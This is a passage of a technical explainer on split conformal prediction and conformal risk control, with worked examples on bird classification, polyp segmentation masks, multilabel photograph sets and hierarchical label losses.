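# Conformal prediction and risk control for image masks, label sets and protein structures

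## How split conformal prediction works and what it guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with at least a probability the user chooses in advance. For example, a classifier for photographs of birds might output "kestrel", while conformal prediction applied to the same classifier might output "kestrel or merlin". If the user chose 90 per cent, then on average at least 90 per cent of such sets contain the right species. The user doesn't need to know how the classifier works. With a reasonable model, a blurred photograph gets more labels than a clear one, so the size of the set is a measure of uncertainty.

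Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces its earliest forms to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer then wrote the first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005, second edition 2022). The original version, now known as full conformal prediction, takes a lot of computation because it retrains the model for every trial label. Each time, it adds the new input to the data with the trial label attached, retrains the model and checks whether the label looks out of place. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) proposed a variant that trains the model only once. Most people now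 use this variant, which statisticians call split conformal prediction because it splits the labelled data into one part for training and another for setting the threshold.

### The procedure

Take a classifier with a fixed list of labels, exactly one of which is correct for each input. For each photograph it outputs one number per label, and the numbers are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities. They may be poor ones. Nothing in the training ensures that a label with probability 0.9 is right nine times in ten, and an overfitted network can be far too confident. Split conformal prediction uses fresh labelled data to correct for this:

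1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and leave it fixed from then on.
2. Hold out n other labelled examples, which play no part in the training. These are the calibration set.
3. Choose a score, a single number that measures how badly a candidate label fits the model's prediction. For a classifier, one minus the model's probability for that label will do. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label.
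4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold λ.
5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all the labels whose score is at most λ.

Suppose the user accepts an error rate of α = 0.2 and has nine calibration photographs, whose scores, in order, are 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.48, 0.72 and 0.95. The last score comes from a photograph for which the model gave the true species a probability of only 0.05. The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth score is 0.72, so λ = 0.72. The procedure therefore returns every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.28.

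For one new photograph, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to kestrel and very little to any other species, so the set is {kestrel}. For a second, it assigns 0.45 to merlin, 0.35 to kestrel and 0.12 to hobby, so the set is {merlin, kestrel}. For a third, no species reaches 0.28, so the set is empty. This score can produce empty sets, which always miss the true species. The guarantee allows them because it limits only how often the sets miss.

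In their tutorial *Conformal Prediction*, which uses the same score, Angelopoulos and Bates (2023) suggest about 500 calibration examples as a moderate number, but nine are enough to illustrate the proof.

### Why the true label is in the set at least 80 per cent of the time

The proof requires only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite archive of patients are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because no patient can be drawn twice.

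Adding the new photograph and its true label to the nine calibration photographs gives ten examples, each with a score. We can't compute the tenth score because we don't know the true label yet, but the score exists, and the argument is about where it falls among the ten. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

Suppose we know the ten scores but not which photograph each one belongs to. Because the ten examples are exchangeable, every way of matching scores to photographs is equally likely. The new photograph's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10.

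The true label is in the set when its score is at most λ, the eighth smallest of the nine calibration scores. This happens exactly when no more than seven calibration scores lie below the true label's score, which means its rank among all ten scores is 8 or less. The probability of that is 8/10, so coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, is exactly 0.8.

The same steps work for any n and α. The rank of the new score is uniform on 1 to n+1, so coverage equals ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1). Rounding up can only help, which gives the lower bound 1 − α, and it adds less than 1/(n+1), so the sets do not overshoot by much either:

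1 − α ≤ P(true label in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The rank uses n+1 because the new example is counted along with the n calibration examples. A threshold chosen to cover 80 per cent of the calibration examples can cover new examples less often than that. With nine calibration examples, this threshold is the eighth score, the same one that step 4 gives. With ten, it is still the eighth score, and the true coverage is 8/11, or about 73 per cent. Step 4 gives the ninth score, which raises the coverage to 9/11, or about 82 per cent.

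If the calibration set is too small for the chosen level, the rank exceeds n and there is no score to pick. For example, with n = 9 and α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈9.5⌉ = 10. The convention is then to set λ to infinity and return every label, which keeps the guarantee but makes the prediction set uninformative. A 95 per cent level needs at least 19 calibration examples, and a 99 per cent level needs at least 99.

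The lower bound on coverage still holds when scores are tied. Ties can push coverage above the upper bound, but by at most the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Users can avoid this by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores.

The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues also presents the procedure as an outlier test run separately on each candidate label. A label's p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the label's own score, plus one, divided by n+1. It measures how ordinary the new example would look among the calibration examples if that label were the true one. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above α. In the bird example, a label with score 0.60 has two calibration scores above it, so its p-value is 3/10 and it is included. A label with score 0.80 has one above it, so its p-value is 2/10,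 which is not above 0.2, and it is excluded.

### What the proof assumes and what it does without

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the data distribution, and it doesn't require a large n. But it doesn't ensure that the sets are small enough to be useful. If the scores are pure random noise, a wrong label's score is as likely as the right one's to fall below the threshold, so at α = 0.2 each label is included with probability 0.8. In a problem with a thousand labels, the sets would contain about 800 labels each, which makes them useless even though coverage still holds. A better model makes the sets smaller, and so does a better score for the same model, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates call the choice of score an important engineering decision.

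The guarantee does require exchangeability, which is easy to break. If the calibration photographs come from one country and the new ones from another, or if the birds change plumage between calibration and use, a new example is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, and the rank of its score among theirs need not be uniform. Reusing training examples for calibration also breaks exchangeability. The model has already adapted to those examples, so their scores are too low, which makes the threshold too low.

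A subtler mistake is to compare two trained models on the calibration set, keep the one with the smaller error, and then calibrate it on the same data. That choice depends on the calibration photographs but not on the new one, so the symmetry between them is lost and the guarantee no longer holds. Making every choice about the model and the score before looking at the calibration set avoids this. Split conformal prediction needs only one training run, but the calibration examples can't be used for training.

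Conformal prediction assumes little about the data, but under the common assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution, other valid methods can't produce much smaller sets. Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman showed that conformal prediction is universal in this setting, meaning that any valid procedure can be converted into a conformal one with little loss of efficiency. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2026) restates their result. The result is about conformal prediction in general, not specifically the split version, which gives up some data to save computing time.

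### An average over inputs and over calibration sets

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that its probability is taken over the random draws of both the new example and the calibration set. Coverage can therefore be lower than the guaranteed level for some kinds of examples or with a particular calibration set.

Take the average over inputs. Suppose three quarters of the photographs are easy and a quarter are hard, and the sets contain the true species for 95 per cent of the easy ones and only 35 per cent of the hard ones. Overall coverage is exactly 80 per cent, as the user requested, and the user with a hard photograph is badly served. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, argue that standard conformal classification tends to fail in just this direction, with good coverage on easy examples at the expense of hard ones. (A useful promise for each single input is out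 of reach without assumptions about the distribution.)

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, which matters most when n is small. If someone calibrates once and then uses the same λ for years, the long-run coverage depends on which nine photographs were in the calibration set. If those photographs happened to be easy, λ will be too low and there will be too many misses for as long as it is used.

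If the examples are drawn independently and their scores have no ties, the distribution of this long-run coverage is known exactly. The coverage for a given λ is the share of all future examples whose score is at most λ. Converting each of the nine calibration scores to this share gives nine values distributed like independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the data. The coverage is the eighth smallest of these values, so it follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with a mean of 0.8, as expected, and a standard deviation of 0.12. About one calibration set in five gives coverage below 70 per cent, and about one in fourteen below 60 per cent.

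The variance of coverage across calibration sets is α(1−α)/(n+2), so it shrinks with more data, and with 999 calibration examples the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 percentage points. This calculation requires independent data. The ten-rank argument still holds if the data are only exchangeable, but coverage for a particular calibration set may then stay far from 1 − α however large n is.

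### One number per example and one yes-or-no event

Split conformal prediction makes few assumptions about the data. It reduces each calibration example, whatever its form, to one number, and the proof uses only the order of those numbers. The guarantee is about a binary event, that the true label is in the prediction set.

Raising the threshold λ can add labels to a set but never removes any, so the sets for different values of λ are nested. The true label's score is the value of λ at which it enters the set, and it stays in the set at all higher values. The score is therefore enough to determine whether the set at any given λ contains the true label. Coverage can also be expressed as a loss that is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalises this loss.

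The ranking argument does not require the answer to be a single label. The answer could be a list of all the objects in a photograph, or the outline of a tumour with thousands of pixels, and the proof would be unchanged. Coverage would then mean that the set contains the whole true answer, so an answer with one pixel missing would count as a miss, just like an answer that is wrong everywhere.

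## Why covering a whole mask or label set produces very large sets

The coverage theorem holds for the outline of a tumour as well as for the species of a bird, but a set that contains every pixel of the image also satisfies its guarantee. When the answer has many parts, conformal prediction with an ordinary neural network often returns sets nearly that large.

### Too many answers to list

Split conformal prediction has to score every possible answer, which is easy when the answer is one of a few hundred bird species. If a photograph can show any combination of 80 kinds of object, there are 2^80 possible label sets, or about 10^24. For a mask on an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible answers has nearly 20,000 digits.

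A score that only checks for an exact match doesn't help. Suppose a candidate label set scores 0 if it is exactly the one the model predicted and 1 otherwise. The threshold can then only be 0 or 1. Cauchois and colleagues point out that the procedure returns only the model's own prediction at 0 and every possible label set at 1, which here means all 2^80 of them.

Practical methods therefore describe the collection of possible answers instead of listing them all. They return an outer set of labels or pixels, with a guarantee that it contains the whole true answer. An outer set of ten labels stands for all 1,024 combinations of those labels. Cauchois and colleagues add an inner set, which should contain only labels that are present. If three of the ten labels are in the inner set, 128 combinations remain.

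This shorthand can itself make the sets larger. If a photograph shows one dog that could belong to any of five breeds, there are five plausible answers, each with one label. The smallest outer set that allows for all of them contains all five breeds, and the inner set is empty. Together they represent 32 label sets, including one with no breeds and one with all five. In the worst case, K plausible answers of one label each expand to all 2^K label sets.

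### The worst pixel sets the threshold

The procedure from the previous section applies easily to outer sets. The model gives each pixel a probability that it belongs to the tumour, and the set at threshold λ contains every pixel whose probability is at least 1 − λ.

The set has to contain every tumour pixel, so an image's score is the value of λ at which the last of them enters the set:

score = 1 − (the lowest probability the model gives to any true pixel).

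Davenport (2024), in *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation*, proves coverage for a score of this kind. If the new image's score is at most λ, its least likely tumour pixel has a probability of at least 1 − λ, so the set contains every tumour pixel. By the ranking argument, this happens with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the model gives 4,999 pixels of a tumour a probability above 0.9 and one pixel at a blurred edge a probability of 0.02. The score is 0.98, the same as if the model had given 0.02 to the entire tumour. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.1, λ is the 900th smallest score, which is the 100th largest. If 100 of the images contain one such pixel each, λ is at least 0.98, and the set for every new image, however clear, includes all pixels with a probability of 0.02 or more. If all the tumours are this size, 100 of about five million tumour pixels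 determine the threshold.

The harm from a low cut-off depends on the probabilities the model gives to the background. Davenport studied PraNet, a network that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images. Its scores are typically high on the polyp, drop just around the edge, and rise again further away. Any cut-off low enough to include the low-scoring pixels at the edge therefore also includes large areas of healthy tissue.

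### How the number of parts raises the bar

If an answer has 100 parts and the set contains each one independently with probability 0.99, the probability that it contains all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To contain all of them 90 per cent of the time, the set must contain each part with probability 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.999, which allows about one miss in 950 instead of one in 100.

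| Number of independent parts | Chance of catching all, at 0.99 per part | Chance needed per part to catch all 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.9989 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99989 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.999989 |

The parts of a real answer are rarely independent, and dependence can raise or lower the chance of covering them all. If the 100 parts are always covered or missed together, the set covers all of them 99 per cent of the time. If no two parts are ever missed on the same image, each is missed on a different 1 per cent of images, so every image has exactly one miss and the set never covers the whole answer.

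If each of K parts has a miss rate of α, the chance of catching all of them is at least 1 − Kα, and Cauchois and colleagues note that per-part guarantees alone imply nothing stronger. To guarantee 90 per cent joint coverage of 100 parts in the worst case, the miss rate per part must be at most 0.1 per cent, which is only slightly stricter than the 0.105 per cent needed if misses are independent.

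The requirement is usually less strict for images, because neighbouring pixels tend to succeed or fail together. If 10,000 pixels fall into 100 independent patches, and each patch succeeds or fails as a whole, the required success rate per pixel drops from 0.999989 to 0.9989.

The worst-pixel score takes advantage of the dependence between pixels without modelling it. For each calibration image, it records how low the cut-off must go to include every true pixel, so pixels missed together in the same image count as one miss. Davenport contrasts this with testing each pixel separately and then correcting for the number of tests, which ignores the dependence. But whatever the dependence, if the model ranks a few true pixels below some of the background, a cut-off low enough to include them also includes that background.

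### What the last few pixels cost

Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, measured how large the sets become for polyps segmented with PraNet. They counted a set as correct if it contained at least a chosen share of the true pixels, and they calibrated for 90 per cent of images to meet that condition. They built the sets either by lowering the cut-off on PraNet's pixel scores or by ignoring the scores and growing the predicted mask outward. The second method takes λ steps, each adding all the pixels that touch the mask. The table gives the size of the resulting set as a multiple of the predicted mask, averaged over 36 random splits of the data.

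| Share of true pixels the set must contain | Lowering the cut-off on pixel scores | Growing the mask outward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 15.0 | 2.0 |

With the pixel scores, going from 90 to 99.9 per cent of the pixels makes the sets about twelve times larger. When the sets are built by growing the mask, the same increase in coverage makes them only 1.6 times larger. Much of the excess therefore comes from PraNet's scores and not from requiring nearly full coverage. Davenport similarly found that scoring pixels by their distance from the edge of the predicted mask gave tighter outer sets than the network's own scores, although the network's scores were better for inner sets.

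Growing the mask keeps the guarantee because the sets are still nested. It works well when the network's mistakes lie along the edge of the predicted mask. If the network misses a separate polyp elsewhere in the image, the mask has to grow across the gap, and one such image in ten is enough to widen the margins for every image. The margins also widen quickly with the confidence level. When the guarantee had to hold for 95 per cent of images instead of 90, masks required to contain 99.9 per cent of the true mask's pixels were 4.8 times the size of the predicted masks.

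The score must be chosen before calibration, so Davenport compared scores on 298 of the 1,798 polyp images and used the other 1,500 for calibration and testing.

### All the labels, or 90 per cent of them

Label sets show the same effect. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of choosing a threshold on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs annotated with 80 kinds of object. An existing network, TResNet, gave each label its own probability, so the probabilities for one photograph need not sum to one. Both methods returned every label whose probability exceeded the threshold. They calibrated on 4,000 photographs, tested on 1,000 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

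One threshold was the ordinary conformal one, for sets that contain all of a photograph's true labels 90 per cent of the time. The other was for sets that contain, on average, 90 per cent of a photograph's true labels, a false negative rate of at most 10 per cent. The conformal sets were larger, but Bates and colleagues plot the sizes as histograms and give no averages in the text, so the comparison doesn't establish by how much.

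Some difference in this direction was to be expected. If the sets contain all the true labels for 90 per cent of photographs, they miss an average of at most 10 per cent of labels per photograph, even if they miss every label in the other photographs. A threshold that meets the stricter goal therefore also meets the looser one, usually with some margin.

The setup also favoured the conformal method in one respect. Its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, while the threshold for the looser goal had to meet that goal for at least 90 per cent of calibration sets. This stricter requirement raises the threshold and enlarges the sets, but the sets for the looser goal were still smaller than the conformal ones.

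Since the network and the family of sets were the same, the gap must come mainly from how each method scores a partly correct answer. If a photograph contains a dog, a bicycle and a bench, and the set leaves out only the bench, one method treats this as a complete failure and the other as a loss of one third. The two scores are the same when a photograph contains a single object, so the gap depends on how many objects the photographs tend to contain.

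### Scores that use the links between labels

A better score might shrink the sets and keep full coverage. The worst-label score looks at each label alone, but labels keep company: a photograph with a table probably has a chair in it too. Cauchois and colleagues therefore score whole label sets. Their score, for which higher means a better fit, adds up one term per label and one term for each of certain pairs of labels:

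s(x, y) = Σₖ φₖ(yₖ, x) + Σ₍ₖ,ₗ₎ ψₖₗ(yₖ, yₗ, x).

Here x is the photograph, and yₖ indicates whether label k is in the candidate set y. The φ terms measure agreement with the classifier, and the ψ terms favour combinations that are common in the training data.

The pairs form a tree, linking all the labels without loops, so 20 labels have 19 pairs. For each label, this structure lets a standard algorithm find the best score of any label set that includes it and the best score of any label set that leaves it out. This takes time proportional to the number of labels and doesn't require listing all 2^K label sets. A label stays out of the outer set if even the best label set that includes it scores below the threshold. It goes into the inner set if even the best label set without it scores below the threshold.

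Cauchois and colleagues tried this on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and aimed for 80 per cent coverage. They compared it with a simpler method that scores each label separately and uses the lowest score among the true labels and the highest among the absent ones. Both methods reached the target with sets of about the same size.

The tree score made coverage more even across inputs. Cauchois and colleagues projected the image features onto random directions and, for each direction, looked for the slice with the worst coverage among those containing at least a fifth of the photographs. For most directions, coverage in the worst slice was higher with the tree score. In a simulation with five labels, where they could compute the coverage for each input, the tree score reached 80 per cent coverage for three quarters of the inputs, while the separate scores reached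 it for 60 per cent of them. When they built the tree score from the classifier's yes-or-no predictions instead of graded ones, the Pascal VOC sets still had the right coverage but were too large to be informative.

They also found a partial remedy for cases like the five dog breeds. It picks two undecided labels that rarely occur together and returns up to four pairs of inner and outer sets, one for each way of settling those two labels. On Pascal VOC, this reduced the number of possible label combinations for more than half of the photographs, by up to a factor of four. Settling more labels this way would rule out more combinations, but each one doubles the number of pairs the user has to read.

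### Shorter descriptions of a set

Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024), in *Conformal Structured Prediction*, make the sets easier to read. They arrange the possible answers in a graph from broad categories to specific ones, with "gymnastic apparatus" above "balance beam", for example, and return at most m nodes. Each node stands for all the specific answers below it. An optimisation program looks for the nodes that include the fewest specific answers whose combined probability under the model is at least a given cut-off.

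These sets may not be nested, because a small change in the cut-off can move the solution to a different branch of the graph. Zhang and colleagues therefore test cut-offs one at a time on the calibration set, starting with the one that gives the largest sets and stopping at the first that fails. They prove that the resulting coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set.

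The paper only cites earlier work for the ordinary average guarantee, and the test it prints is slightly too lenient. The test accepts up to (n+1)α misses among the calibration examples, one more than the rank rule allows. With nested sets, nine examples and α = 0.2, it would accept two misses, and coverage would be about 70 per cent instead of 80. The difference is negligible with thousands of examples.

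One test question asks when the building at 7 Lincoln Square was completed, and the answer is 1979. The ordinary conformal set contains six years, 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. At an error rate of 10 per cent and with up to four intervals, the interval method returns 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019, which is shorter to write but contains eight years. With a single interval it returns 1979–2019, which contains 41 years. The language model behind these sets answered only about a third of such questions correctly, so no valid method could have made the sets very small.

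This approach doesn't carry over to masks or to photographs with many objects. In the graph, exactly one specific answer is correct for each input, and the probabilities of the specific answers sum to one. If 80 labels can occur together, each possible label set would have to be a specific answer, which again gives 2^80 answers. The closest case Zhang and colleagues tried is a number written as two or three handwritten digits, where the node "12_" stands for the numbers 120 to 129. Three digits give only 1,000 specific answers.

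For masks, a short list of complete candidates is possible if the user doesn't require an exact match. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that guarantees at least one mask in the list overlaps the true one to a chosen degree, measured as the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. The coverage this method can reach depends on the network, because a longer list doesn't help if the network never proposes a mask close to the true one.

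### Why pixels are not separate examples

A guarantee on each pixel may seem simpler than one on all pixels at once. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Brunekreef, Marcus and colleagues, 2023) treats a segmentation network as a collection of classifiers, one for each pixel location, each of which can return "tumour", "background" or both.

To calibrate the classifier for one location, we take the score at that location in every calibration image. The images are exchangeable, so the ranking proof applies to each location separately. But 100 images provide only 100 calibration examples per location, however many pixels they have, and labelled medical images are scarce. Even with a 90 per cent guarantee at every location, almost every image would still contain some wrong pixels, as calculated earlier.

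Pooling the pixels of all the calibration images doesn't solve the shortage of calibration data, even though 100 images of 256 by 256 pixels contain more than six million pixels. The pooled pixels aren't exchangeable with the pixels of a new image, because swapping one of the new image's pixels with one from a calibration image would change the joint distribution. Pixels in the same image share a patient, a camera and the lighting, so a pixel from another image would not match its neighbours.

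Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are nine calibration images with 1,000 pixels each, and that all the pixels in an image have nearly the same score. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the score of rank ⌈9,001 × 0.95⌉ = 8,551 among the 9,000 pooled scores, which belongs to the hardest of the nine images. The sets for a new image are correct at every pixel if it is easier than that one, and wrong at every pixel if it is harder. The new image is the hardest of the ten with probability 1/10, so coverage is 90 per cent instead of 95. The 9,000 scores come from only nine independent images, which are too few for a 95 per cent guarantee.

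Pooling provides approximate coverage on average over the pixels of a new image. If all the images have the same number of pixels, the shortfall is at most 1/(n+1), where n is the number of images. (This follows from the theorem behind conformal risk control, which a later section proves.) But individual pixels can still be severely miscalibrated, as Brunekreef and colleagues warn. If a tumour fills 5 per cent of every image, a method that labels every pixel "background" has 95 per cent coverage on average and misses every tumour.

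Their own method groups pixel locations with similar scores and pools only within each group, a compromise between pooling all pixels and calibrating each one separately. With few calibration images, its coverage errors were much lower than those of either alternative. The evidence is experimental, since the same calibration images determine both the groups and the thresholds, and pixels within a group come from shared images.

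Object detection has the same problem. Davenport notes that some methods count every box drawn around an object as a separate calibration example, although boxes in the same image depend on each other. The valid alternative is to treat all the boxes in an image as one answer.

Drawing parts at random also gives an exact guarantee for them. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) applies this method to images that show up to two handwritten digits. The method draws one true label at random from each calibration image and calibrates on those labels. There is one example per image, so exchangeability holds, and the set for a new image contains a randomly drawn true label with probability at least 1 − α. In the experiment, keeping every digit with a probability above 0.5 included 58.8 per cent of the true labels, and calibrating on randomly drawn labels raised this to the 90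 per cent target.

The set for an image with two digits may contain only one of them. A randomly drawn true label is then in the set half the time, which equals the share of true labels the set contains. The same is true for any image, so the probability that a set contains a random true label is the average share of true labels that the sets contain. Ordinary conformal prediction can therefore reach the looser of the two goals in the MS COCO comparison, but it wastes data because it uses only one label from each image.

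### When the set should contain everything

Davenport argues that in medical imaging a guarantee for the whole outline is worth having despite the larger sets. If 90 per cent of outer sets contain the entire tumour, a surgeon can treat the tissue outside as clear at that level of confidence. If the guarantee covers only the share of tumour pixels caught, the missed pixels could all lie along one edge, where they matter most for the operation. Davenport compares this to choosing, in multiple testing, whether to limit the chance of any false finding or the expected share of false findings. The stricter option detects less, but errors in the outline can lead to inadequate treatment if it is too small or unnecessary intervention if it is too large.

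Davenport's method therefore also returns an inner set, whose pixels should all belong to the tumour. A joint guarantee of 90 per cent allows a 10 per cent error rate, and Davenport assigns 2 percentage points of it to the inner set and 8 to the outer set because PraNet identifies a polyp's core more reliably than its edge. If an outer region contains no inner region, a doctor should check whether there is a polyp there at all. The guarantee applies to the mask as a whole. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, for inner masks, that the guarantee describes how often the procedure succeeds over many images and gives no probability for any single pixel.

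Full coverage is the right goal when missing one part does about as much harm as missing many. For example, a robot must avoid every obstacle in its path because a single collision is enough to cause damage. Full coverage also produces smaller sets when the answer has few parts, or when the model's mistakes stay close to its predicted outline.

Requiring a set to cover every part of the true answer makes less sense when individual parts of that answer are uncertain. Two doctors who outline the same polyp will rarely agree on every pixel, so the error at the worst pixel may come more from the person who drew the outline than from the model. Mossina and Friedrich call requiring every pixel overly conservative in some rare cases, so they let the user lower the required share. At 99.9 per cent, a set can miss five pixels of a 5,000-pixel polyp and still count as correct, but missing six counts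 as a complete failure.

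## Replacing "contains the truth" with a loss

In the previous section, an outer set of pixels represented every mask that fits inside it. Risk-controlling methods treat that set as the prediction itself. The true mask is also a set of pixels, so we can measure how much of the tumour lies outside the prediction. The user chooses such a measurement, called the loss, and bounds its average instead of the chance of any error.

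The set grows as before, by lowering a cut-off on the model's probabilities. If f(x)ⱼ is the probability that part j of the input x belongs to the answer, then

Cλ(x) = {j : f(x)ⱼ ≥ 1 − λ}.

At λ = 0.5 the set contains every pixel with a probability of at least one half, and at λ = 1 it is the whole image.

### Conditions on the sets and on the loss

The sets must be nested, meaning that if λ₁ < λ₂, then Cλ₁(x) lies inside Cλ₂(x) for every input x. Lowering a probability cut-off gives nested sets however bad the probabilities are, and so does growing a mask outward. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) rewrites several established conformal methods as different nested families, where the score of an example is the smallest λ at which its set contains the truth.

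The loss L(y, S) compares the true answer y with a returned set S, and enlarging S must never raise it. Bates and colleagues state this requirement in terms of sets, while Angelopoulos and colleagues require that each example's loss never rise as λ grows. The loss isn't used to train the model, so a user can change it without retraining the network.

The loss must also have an upper bound B, because otherwise a single rare example could dominate the average without appearing in the calibration set. B is 1 for most of the losses in this section, but distances between the parts of a protein have no natural upper bound and need separate treatment. The loss at the largest λ must be at most α for every example, so that the method always has a safe setting to fall back on. For masks, this holds because the largest λ selects the whole image, so nothing is missed.

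(There is also a technical condition, right-continuity, under which the loss takes the lower value at the exact λ where it drops. The cut-off above satisfies it, since a pixel enters as soon as its probability equals 1 − λ.)

These conditions exclude losses that penalise wrongly included pixels, such as the false discovery rate or the overlap between two masks, because these losses can rise as the set grows.

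### The share of the truth that a set misses

The most common choice for masks and label sets is

L(y, S) = 1 − |y ∩ S| / |y|,

where the bars count pixels or labels. If a tumour has 5,000 pixels and the set contains 4,600 of them, the loss is 0.08, however much healthy tissue the set includes. The average of this loss over images is the false negative rate (FNR), so a bound of 0.1 means that the sets catch, on average, at least 90 per cent of each tumour.

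Each image counts equally in this average, whatever the size of its tumour. If one set contains none of a 100-pixel tumour and another contains all of a 10,000-pixel tumour, the average loss is 0.5, although the two sets together contain 99 per cent of the tumour pixels.

The loss needs a separate definition for images without a tumour, because the formula divides zero by zero. Setting it to 0 satisfies all the conditions but makes the target easier to meet. If half the images have no tumour, a bound of 0.1 over all images allows an average loss of 0.2 on the others. A user who wants to capture 90 per cent of each tumour, on average, among patients who have one should calibrate only on images with tumours.

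### A large lesion and a small one

Within a single image, the missed share depends mostly on the largest lesion. Bates and colleagues therefore also define a loss that averages over lesions:

L(y, S) = (1 / number of lesions) × Σ (missed pixels of the lesion / all pixels of the lesion).

A lesion here is a connected region of the true mask, where pixels that touch at a side or a corner count as connected.

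Suppose an image has a lesion of 4,900 pixels and another of 100. Set A contains the whole large lesion and none of the small one. Set B contains all of the small lesion and 80 per cent of the large one.

| | Missed in the large lesion | Missed in the small lesion | Share of all lesion pixels missed | Missed share averaged over lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Set B | 980 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.10 |

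The two losses rank the sets in opposite order. Someone who needs the total area of diseased tissue should prefer A, and someone deciding where to take biopsies should prefer B.

Averaging over lesions still doesn't protect each one. In an image with ten lesions, a loss of 0.1 can mean that one was missed completely. A stricter loss, also monotone, is the largest missed share among the lesions. Both versions are sensitive to careless annotation, since a single stray pixel in the true mask counts as a separate lesion.

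### Which parts should enter first

The guarantee holds for any nested family, but the size of the sets depends on the order in which parts enter. Bates and colleagues found the best order for losses that add up over the missed parts:

L(y, S) = Σ ℓ(y, z), summed over all parts z outside S,

where ℓ(y, z) is the cost of leaving out z when the truth is y. For a given input x, let v(z) be the expected cost of leaving out z, averaged over the possible truths. The best rule includes z whenever v(z) is at least some cut-off c, with the same c for every input. If the probabilities behind v are exactly right, no other method with the same or lower risk returns smaller sets on average.

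The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose another method returns smaller sets on average. To get from the rule's sets to the other method's sets, we remove some parts, each with v of at least c, and add others, each with v below c. On average we remove more than we add, so the removals raise the risk by more than the additions lower it, and the other method has a higher risk than the rule.

In the simplest case, there is one true label, and the loss for missing it depends on which label it is. In Bates and colleagues' example of brain scans, the loss is 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for missing a normal scan. If a scan has a 1 per cent chance of showing a stroke and a 90 per cent chance of being normal, multiplying each loss by its probability gives a v of 1 for "stroke" and 0.09 for "normal", so "stroke" enters the set first even though the scan is probably normal.

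When the loss is the missed share of labels, ranking labels by probability is not always best. Suppose a photograph shows either a cat alone, with probability 0.4, or a table, a chair and a cup, with probability 0.6. The table is more likely than the cat, but leaving out the cat when it is there adds 1 to the loss, while leaving out the table adds only a third. So v is 0.4 for the cat and 0.2 for the table, and the set {cat} has an expected loss of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for {table}. Angelopoulos and colleagues rank labels by probability in their experiments and say that their choice of sets is only for illustration.

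The loss averaged over lesions also has this additive form. In the example above, each missed pixel adds 1/200 to the loss if it is in the small lesion and 1/9,800 if it is in the large one, so a pixel of the small lesion counts 49 times as much. Bates and colleagues do not compute v for masks, but they adjust the scores in the same direction by finding the separate peaks in the network's output and dividing the scores of each region by the region's maximum. This would raise the peak of a faint small lesion from 0.3 to 1, but it would also raise the peak of a faint false alarm to 1.

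In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities. The guarantee still holds when the probabilities are wrong, but the sets may no longer be the smallest, as Mossina and Friedrich found in their polyp tests.

### Credit for near misses

Calling a merlin a kestrel is a smaller mistake than calling it a teapot, and a loss can reflect this if the labels form a tree. The method starts at the most probable label and climbs the tree until the labels at or below the current node have a total probability of at least λ. It returns that node, which may be as specific as "kestrel" or as broad as "bird".

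The loss is the number of steps from the returned node to the nearest ancestor of the true label (counting the true label as its own ancestor), divided by the depth of the tree. Suppose a model gives kestrel 0.5, merlin 0.3 and golden eagle 0.1. At λ = 0.5 the method returns "kestrel", at 0.8 "falcon" and at 0.9 "bird of prey". If the bird is a golden eagle, these answers are two, one and zero steps off. (The formula that both papers print has the opposite sign, which would make the sets shrink as λ grows.)

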